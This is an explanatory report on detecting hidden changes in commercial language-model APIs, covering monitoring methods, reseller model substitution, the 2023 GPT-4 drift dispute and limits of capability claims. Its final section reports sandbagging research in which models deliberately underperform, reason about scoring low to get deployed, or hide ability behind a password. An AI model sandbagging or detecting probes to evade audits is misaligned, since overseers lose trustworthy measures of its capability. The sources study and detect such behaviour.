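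Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure monitors' sensitivity. It makes 58 variants of a model, and they applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 290 variants in all. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one training example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had a fraction of their weights removed, from 1 in 1,024 upwards. A simulated server handled the probes alongside unrelated requests to reproduce the fluctuations of a real server.

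They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Tokens per comparison | Cost per year |
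|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | about 49,000 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall AUC is only weak evidence that log probabilities are more accurate than algebra questions, though the two methods clearly differ in cost. Log probabilities also did much better on the smallest changes. The smallest removal detected with an AUC of at least 0.9 was 1 weight in 1,024 for log probabilities, 1 in 16 for algebra questions, and half the weights for Model Equality Testing. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper mainly because TinyChange includes far smaller changes.

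The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one answer per prompt per hour, but each comparison in the benchmark used ten new answers. A monitor costing $0.14 a year would therefore take ten hours to collect enough answers for one comparison. Collecting ten new answers every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

An AUC also averages over all alarm thresholds, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at the strict threshold an hourly monitor needs.

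All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices rather than the original weights. One ordinary training step moved the weights of one small Qwen model by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one LoRA step moved them by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 LoRA steps to cover the distance of a single ordinary step. The benchmark used the same low learning rate for both, but developers commonly use higher rates for LoRA, so real LoRA updates are probably easier to detect than these.

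### Four months on 189 endpoints

Single-token requests cost so little that Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months in 2025. They tracked each endpoint for a little under three months on average, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years.

The field study's alarm rule was much stricter than the laboratory test. Each hour the monitor compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It recorded a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the field study counted only large shifts and could have missed many smaller ones.

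Under this rule, there were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Two of the 37 occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate events is slightly lower. Fireworks had the highest rate, with 9 changes in 4.1 endpoint-years. Chutes had 11 in 13.0, and xAI had 1 in 2.8. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

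Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts one of these models can change the precision, software or hardware even though the published weights stay the same.

Nobody outside the providers knows what happened in any of the 37 cases. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed dates and causes, the researchers can't calculate a false alarm rate or a detection rate for real endpoints.

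### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, but B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the others, so at temperature 0 a small change to the weights leaves the answer the same. A border input is a prompt for which the top two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding errors and other traffic on the server can then tip the choice either way, so the answer varies between identical requests. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns the same token every time.

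A low temperature magnifies small differences. If the gap between two tokens' scores is δ and the temperature is τ, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/τ)), ignoring all other tokens. A change in the weights that moves δ from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.001 it raises it to 99.995%. The paper derives a general signal-to-noise ratio for such a change:

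SNR² = (1/τ²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh*

The vector *h* is the direction the weights moved, *J* describes how the token scores respond to the weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the token choice. As the temperature τ falls, if one token is clearly ahead, Σ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/τ² grows, and the signal disappears. If two tokens are tied for the lead, Σ does not vanish, so the signal grows without limit. The theory assumes exact ties, which real-valued scores should almost never produce, but limited numerical precision and server noise create many near-ties that behave the same way.

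To find border inputs, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline. Each later check samples five border inputs three times each and measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new proportions of each answer. For an unchanged 50–50 border input, three samples give an average distance of 0.25 by chance alone. If the model now always gives one of the two answers, the distance is 0.5. If it gives only answers that were not in the baseline, the distance is 1.

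B3IT detected TinyChange variants of nine open-weight models with an AUC of 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. The best text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year. B3IT's price covers 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 a year quoted for log-probability tracking covers one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

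Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with more prompts and some extra spending on reasoning tokens. The search failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first output token was not visible. The survey excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so its coverage figures may not apply to the most expensive models, which are often the ones auditors care about most.

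An earlier group of 53 endpoints was checked once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if an average distance below 0.5 for at least four days was followed by at least four days above 0.5. This rule excludes brief disturbances but cannot detect a change in the first or last few days. Eight endpoints met it, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is almost three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the endpoints and alarm rules differed too much for a fair comparison.

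One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two other alarms, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, concerned a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected to a newer version six days earlier, so those two companies may have done the same.

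### A fixed set of prompts for every endpoint

After a change, a prompt may no longer be on the border between two answers, so B3IT may have to search for new ones. The Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues, which compares embeddings of sampled text, needs no search because it uses the same prompts for every model. In controlled trials, it raised an alarm at the next fingerprint when the researchers replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model or a newer Qwen. It did the same when they switched the software that ran the model, and when they quantized a 14-billion-parameter model to 8-bit numbers. Each change caused one alarm, and the monitor raised no others.

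These results are encouraging, but the trials are few and the paper gives no error rates. Each fingerprint also takes more than fifty times as many requests as a B3IT check, but fingerprints can help identify who is serving a model. Over two days in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several providers of the same Kimi model, and each provider's fingerprints most closely matched that provider's other fingerprints. Fingerprints from the endpoint of Moonshot, which created the model, never set off an alarm.

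### Resellers that may serve another model

A reseller that claims to forward customers' requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, could send them to a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. To detect this, an identity test compares the reseller's endpoint with the official one, rather than with an earlier version of the same endpoint.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and tested the 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a tool that sends specially written queries and finds the closest match in a list of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, the GPT-5 sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Three more endpoints matched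 the right model, but with unusually large deviations.

Not all eleven mismatches are evidence of cheating. In four of them, the match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that substitution. LLMmap may have been wrong in those cases, or the reseller may have routed requests carelessly. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports a conclusion about the underlying model but doesn't prove it or establish intent.

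The researchers also tested the tools on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with substituted models. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutions in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. The three substitutions imitated ones that the tools had already found in the field, so the tools could miss less obvious substitutions more often.

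A monitor can also identify a model correctly but miss a large drop in its accuracy. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's own endpoint. LLMmap is meant to be insensitive to small variations in a model, and it was evidently also insensitive to whatever caused this drop.

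Newer tests are designed to be cheaper and to have known error rates. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random pick some options much more often than others, and these frequencies differ between models. If the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of answers and a substitute does so in 30%, 50 answers are enough to tell them apart, because the gap is more than four times the sampling error.

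The test uses five such questions, with 50 answers to each from the reseller and 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question, and a formula then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the strongest evidence. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined in detail, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference between $0.06 and $0.96.

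The test's weakness is its sensitivity to settings. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model but changed its instructions or sampling in 26 ways. Requests for direct answers, lowercase or a particular data format caused the test to reject DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust, but even minor changes led to rejection in up to 31% of audits. An honest reseller that adds a house style to every request could therefore fail the test. However, some of the largest changes to Claude and DeepSeek set off no alarms.

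*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the genuine model may repeatedly give a specific answer that other models don't. It detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions among 16 endpoints and rejected none of the 16 genuine cases. With so few genuine cases, a false alarm rate as high as 17% would still be consistent with this result.

Resellers can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If the original model picks 7 in 60% of its answers to a question and the substitute picks it in 30%, sending a tenth of requests to the substitute lowers the overall share only to 57%. Fifty answers are too few to reveal that difference. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the estimated share of substituted requests was typically off by about 6 percentage points when the true share was half. They haven't tested their method on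 a live reseller that mixes models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the same problem by looking for individual answers that are very unusual for the claimed model. When an honest provider changes its settings, all the answers tend to shift somewhat, while partial substitution adds a few that remain unusual. The paper reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and keeps false alarms under control across a range of honest providers.

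### What each test needs

| Test | Source | Access needed | Requests per check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Gao and colleagues | Text, and a reference to sample | 200 to 250 | Up to $0.93 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking | Chauvin and colleagues | Log probabilities | 10 in the laboratory | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| B3IT | Chauvin and colleagues | Text at temperature 0, with a visible first token | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
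| Stability Monitor | Leshin and colleagues | Text | 800 | None given |
| Finite-choice questions | Miao and colleagues | Text, and a trusted endpoint | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

Price is no longer a serious obstacle to monitoring, but access still is. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on it, and of the 710 that responded, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also change without warning. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. This blocked single-token requests there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own interface. Providers could also recognise probes and treat them differently, which would defeat any of these tests.

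### What an alarm means

Few of the alarms have a known or likely cause, and those causes differ widely. Together AI had replaced one model with another. In December 2025 Stability Monitor raised an alarm on an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. At Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

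All three were real changes, so none of the alarms was false in the statistical sense. For someone who relies on an audit, though, the first change would invalidate the identity claim and the third would hardly matter. The test results alone don't distinguish these cases. After an alarm, an operator can use a tool such as LLMmap to check whether the endpoint now resembles another known model, or ask the provider, though the replies to Chauvin and colleagues show that providers may not answer.

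Labels from the provider are not much help either. OpenAI attaches a code called system_fingerprint to its responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that no endpoint was stable enough for an audit finding to keep applying to it, even when the model name included a fixed date. Chauvin and colleagues, by contrast, recorded no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The two studies did not cover the same endpoints over the same period, but their results are compatible if most configuration changes have little effect on the output. In that case, if a monitor raised an alarm at every new code, most of its alarms would be due to routine maintenance.

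### Cryptographic proof

A provider could instead prove which model produced an answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider shows that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof without baselines or alarm thresholds, but generating it requires a lot of extra computation. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a commercial service. Another system, TOPLOC, uses a compact digest of the model's internal calculations and needs much less computation.

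Another method is hardware attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces a cryptographic statement of what it is running. All of these methods require the provider's cooperation, whereas behavioural tests do not, so Ristea and Mavroudis regard attestation and behavioural fingerprints as complementary.

A proof about the weights would not cover the whole system, and neither does Anthropic's promise about its model IDs. Ristea and Mavroudis also count the system prompt, safety filters, tools and routing as configuration, so a provider would have to include these in the attested system. Otherwise, an outsider would still need to sample the system's behaviour.

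## What does a change in behaviour say about capability?

An alarm shows that a system's answers have changed, but not whether its capabilities have improved or declined. A 2023 dispute over GPT-4 was about this difference.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by giving both the same questions. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the researchers didn't have to detect a change and wanted to know what it had done.

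| Task | What counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a short interval | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Easy programming problems | Code runs as submitted and passes the tests | 52% | 10% |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia passages | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
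| Opinion survey questions | Any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

Both mathematics prompts asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers to the prime questions averaged 638 characters, compared with 4 for the June version, which usually just answered "No". When the researchers dropped the request for steps, the accuracy gap almost closed. March GPT-4 scored 59.6% on primes and 27.0% on happy numbers, while June GPT-4 scored 51.0% and 32.0%. Most of the accuracy was therefore lost when the model stopped writing out its steps.

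GPT-3.5's accuracy on primes, by contrast, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its official answer was wrong even when its reasoning reached the correct conclusion.

### The objection and the revised paper

The first version of the paper had only four tasks, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly determines which capabilities appear in its answers. On that view, behaviour should vary a lot between versions and capability very little. (If fine-tuning can also add abilities, a changed answer could reflect either.)

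They also found a flaw in the prime test, which at that point contained 500 numbers, all of them prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, March GPT-4 would therefore score much higher because of what it tended to guess. In its written working for 19,997, March GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and then declared the number prime without doing the divisions. In the coding test, the researchers had checked only whether the code ran as submitted, and June GPT-4 had started adding text around it.

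The later version of the paper deals with both points. For the programming problems, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code from the models' answers and ran the tests again. June GPT-4 rose from 10% to 70%, while March GPT-4 stayed at 52%. The June version had been putting its programs between triple quotation marks, which the automatic judge could not run. With only 50 problems, 35 passes against 26 is weak evidence of improvement and no evidence of decline.

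March GPT-4 scored 84.0% on the revised prime test, which has 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%, but one that looked only at the last digit, answering "composite" for an even digit or a 5 and "prime" otherwise, would score 84%. It would get all the primes right and about 67% of the composites, which Chen and colleagues drew at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. The critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, had excluded composites with a factor below 30 from their own test to prevent that kind of shortcut, so the new result does not necessarily contradict theirs.

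That matches March GPT-4's score, though it doesn't prove that the model worked this way. Chen and colleagues do report that it recognised composites divisible by 2 or 5, and that it once wrote that 4,323 was not divisible by 3 (it is 3 × 1,441). The two sets of results are probably compatible, because March GPT-4 could do the easy part of the task and neither version showed it could do the hard part.

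The happy-number results are harder to explain as a guessing habit. March GPT-4 got the exact count right 83.6% of the time when it wrote out the steps, so it had a skill that June GPT-4 did not display. To find out whether the June version had lost the skill, a tester would need a prompt that got it to write out the steps. In a later summary of the dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. Zou himself said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

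None of this helped a developer whose software had relied on the March answers. By June, a floor claim about GPT-4's performance with those exact prompts would have been false, while a ceiling claim about its mathematics would have been unaffected, because a lower score cannot refute a claim about the most a model can do.

### From an alarm to an estimate

After an alarm, an operator can start checking for a change in capability by rerunning the audit's benchmark with the same questions, prompts, settings and scoring program. The operator also needs to know how much the results ordinarily vary between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs, so chance could explain only a small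 part of the difference.

The time of the rerun may matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632 and showed no significant trend. But about a fifth of the variation in the three-hourly averages followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the score by up to 0.14. The researchers suspect that server load caused these rhythms, but they didn't measure it, and they tested only one problem on one model. An average of ten answers has a sampling error of about 0.08, so no single set of ten could have revealed the pattern.

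Chauvin and colleagues monitored the log probabilities of the same dated GPT-4o version between June and December 2025 and flagged no change. The findings don't conflict, because their rule ignored small shifts and compared blocks of 24 hourly responses, in which a daily rhythm would largely cancel out. An operator who reruns a benchmark can get similar protection by spreading the questions over a full week, or at least by running it at the same hours as the audit.

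Other repeated tests have found less change. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend, and its average results were fairly stable even though it responded faster at the weekend. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) compared solutions that GPT-4o and o1-preview each produced six weeks apart and found a strong difference only for GPT-4o on one problem.

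The total score can hide most of the changes in individual answers. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% could therefore have gone from right to wrong while 4.0% went from wrong to right. Comparing the results question by question shows which kind of question was affected. Knowing in advance how hard each question is helps, as the two sets of composites show. For a ceiling claim, the most useful questions are those just beyond what the audited system could do, because a new success there would matter most.

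The operator should also vary the prompts and answer formats, and score the same answers by both a strict rule and a lenient one. If only the strict score changes, the format has changed. This comparison would have explained much of the fall in the programming scores. It could also expose a false improvement. March GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia task through an agent built with LangChain, a software framework that required answers in a particular format. The model found the right answer to a question about two people's political parties, but LangChain rejected it because of the format.

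The last step is to try to elicit more of the model's capability by giving it more room to reason, better tools and more attempts. Asking the March version of GPT-4 to work step by step raised its happy-number score from 27.0% to 83.6% with no change to the weights. If the rerun keeps the audit's weak prompts, it measures only whether the score under those prompts has changed.

Even a careful rerun produces a benchmark score, which may differ from usefulness in practice. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers judged code that AI systems had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Maintainers also reject some of the human-written reference solutions, and METR adjusted for this. The share of AI solutions they would accept was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automatic tests. It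 also seemed to grow 9.6 points a year more slowly, though METR considers that result shaky. A rise of a few points after an alarm could therefore make little difference to people who use the code.

### Sensitivity and relevance

The most sensitive monitors provide the least information about capability. Monitoring log probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but that step may not affect any task users care about. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using alarms from these monitors to trigger a fuller investigation.

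A sensitive monitor can also miss a change that matters. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming agent, in March and April 2026 caused users to report worse results. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. None of these changes affected the API, so a monitor that sent probes there would not have detected them.

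A monitor that reads only the first token can also miss changes in answer length. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged, though they think such changes are rare. GPT-4's mathematics scores show how much accuracy can depend on how much working the model writes out.

Repeated benchmarks are more relevant, but they cost much more. DailyBench, a project that Jacob Phillips started in 2025, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a general benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues report that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about $200 in total, or 25 cents per model per run, which is little for a company but was evidently too much for a volunteer project with no end date.

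Tests of difficult work cost far more than that. One public tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Its apparent maker estimated on Hacker News that this would cost $100 to $150 a day at the normal price per token, and uses a $200-a-month subscription instead. The maker also admitted that the daily results are too uncertain to be very useful and weekly totals work better. With a pass rate near 50%, chance alone can move a score from 50 tasks by up to 14 points in either direction, at 95% confidence. A week of runs reduces this to about 5 points.

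In another discussion on Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five repeats would reduce the margin of error to about 2.5 points, but at $2 to $3 a task they would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said the company had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The tracker completes only about 100 runs in two days, too few to distinguish a drop much smaller than ten points from chance.

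Some projects save money by using smaller tests. In November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page described a schedule of coding tests every four hours, reasoning and tool-use tests daily, and brief hourly probes for sharp drops. Each group of tests has its own Page–Hinkley detector. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes seven fixed prompts, repeated every four hours. The project reports changes but not their causes. Seven prompts can reveal that a model has started to fail basic logic puzzles, but they cover too little to estimate a capability.

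### One success and many failures

One verified success shows that a system can do a task, but no number of failures can prove that it cannot, because there are always conditions that have not been tried.

A success needs verification. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is very weak evidence of capability, because a guess is right half the time. Guessing would produce ten correct answers in a row only once in 1,024 tries on average. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the task is to write a program that passes unseen tests, but the tester still has to rule out a leaked answer or a shortcut. A single success also doesn't establish reliability, so it gives little support to a floor claim that specifies a high success rate.

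While investigating the Claude Code problems, Anthropic gave two models the faulty code changes to review, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 could find that bug under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't, since it might have found the bug with a different prompt or on another attempt.

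Failures can still limit how often a system succeeds under fixed conditions. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If all 300 attempts fail, the success rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is 0.1% after 3,000 failures and 26% after 10.

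A 1% limit on the success rate may be less reassuring than it looks. At exactly 1%, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance. If the user can easily check whether an attempt worked, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't, a 1% success rate may be all the user needs.

The attempts must also be independent and on the right task. Three hundred requests at temperature 0 may return nearly the same answer each time, so they count as little more than one attempt. If the tester tries 30 tasks ten times each, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate across all 30. For any one task, ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

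The limit does not apply to better elicitation, because changing the prompt or the tools changes *p*. It also does not carry over to a new model. If an alarm reveals that a provider has replaced the weights, the 300 failures came from a system that is no longer in use, and the tester has to start again. Repeating the 300 attempts at $2 to $3 each would cost $600 to $900 for a single task.

### Evidence from ordinary use

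Users try far more tasks and prompts than any tester, so their experience can reveal abilities and failures that tests before release missed. The best-documented cases are failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A benchmark that scores only the final result can miss errors that the model later corrects, although users still lose time to them.

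Anthropic also missed the 2026 problems in its tests at first. It had tested the instruction to keep answers short for several weeks without seeing a decline. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained. It removed one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Detailed logs can be more informative than complaints. The technology blog Rentier Digital reports that Laurenzo, a director of AI infrastructure at the chip maker AMD, analysed 234,760 actions that Claude Code had taken with its tools. The number of files it read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, and after 8 March violations of a rule against stopping too early rose from none to about ten a day. She concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks".

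The logs are good evidence that the product's behaviour had changed, but much weaker evidence for her conclusion, which is about the limit of what the model can do. Anthropic fixed the problems by restoring the effort setting, correcting the bug and removing the instruction, so the model probably had the ability throughout. What users see may also change for unrelated reasons. On Hacker News, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, responded to one detailed analysis by saying that a recent change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it.

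Users also decide which tasks a system receives, and this can change its success rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are easy, it succeeds 78% of the time. As users come to trust it, they may send it harder work, and once half the requests are hard, a monitor of production traffic would record a success rate of only 60%. Sorting requests by difficulty would correct for this, but only if someone can judge difficulty without looking at whether the model succeeded.

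Complaints are also a biased sample of users' experience. One Hacker News user pointed out that a few lucky weeks could raise expectations, so that an ordinary run of errors would later look like a decline. Dissatisfied users may also leave and stop providing evidence. AMD's team moved to another provider during the Claude Code problems, after which its logs could no longer be used to check whether the product had recovered.

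For rare or dangerous abilities, it is hard to know how many people tried to elicit them. Suppose a million conversations contain no working exploit, but only 30 users seriously tried to get one. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 10%, rather than the 3 in a million it would give if every conversation were an attempt. Even the 10% limit applies only to the prompts those 30 users happened to use.

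## What can a behavioural monitor not see?

A properly working monitor raises no alarm when a claim is wrong for a reason that leaves the sampled answers unchanged. An operator can avoid missing slow drift by keeping the audit's baseline, but other blind spots are harder to fix, and a better alarm rule would not help with most of them.

### Underperformance that began before the audit

Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but solved only 30% at the audit because it was sandbagging. The monitor's baseline is then 30%, and more probes would only measure that figure more precisely.

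Sandbagging is hard to measure because it is a shortfall from the model's true capability, which may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore mostly study models they have caused to underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term to AI evaluation in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then missed questions that it answered readily under control instructions. In another study, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. These experiments show that models can sandbag when given an instruction or a reason, but not how often they do so otherwise.

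*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with co-authors from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password. To show that the ability was there, each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. A second team of three or four people, who didn't know the password, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

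In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging and called it the only model that should be deployed, but gave each honest model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the rules for winning led the team to exaggerate its probabilities. One of the honest models was a small model padded to look larger, and the team mistook its real weakness for sandbagging.

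In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test task and measured how much the model's score rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak underperformed. A later analysis found that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

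| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Text | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Text | Often raised honest models' scores as much as sandbaggers' |
| Looking for signs of deception in activations | Weights | Pointed to Cedar, but gave false signals on other models |
| Adding noise to activations (after the game) | Weights | Ambiguous, with some false positives |
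| Training on one solution to the same test | Weights and training | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but sometimes raised honest models' scores |
| Training on a different test | Weights and training | Worked on broad sandbagging but not on Oak's narrow kind |
| Training the model not to refuse | Weights and training | No improvement in the sandbaggers |

A monitor that sends probes to an endpoint can use only the first two methods, which were the least reliable. Even training, the most successful method, could overstate how much ability a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the 35-point rise from training probably included some new learning. Training also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on a difficult science test.

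The study is too small to give a detection rate, since it covered ten models, including those in a trial game, and one team of auditors. Its models were also trained directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that further training may restore performance more easily in these models than in one that sandbags for its own reasons. But a model that reasons about its strategy may leave written evidence.

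*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. In nearly all of them, the written reasoning contained the decision to underperform, and replacing that reasoning with reasoning from a control run restored the correct answer. A second language model recognised the decision even when it was worded indirectly, and a search for 22 keywords found no cases that this model had missed. Both methods require the full reasoning, which many providers hide.

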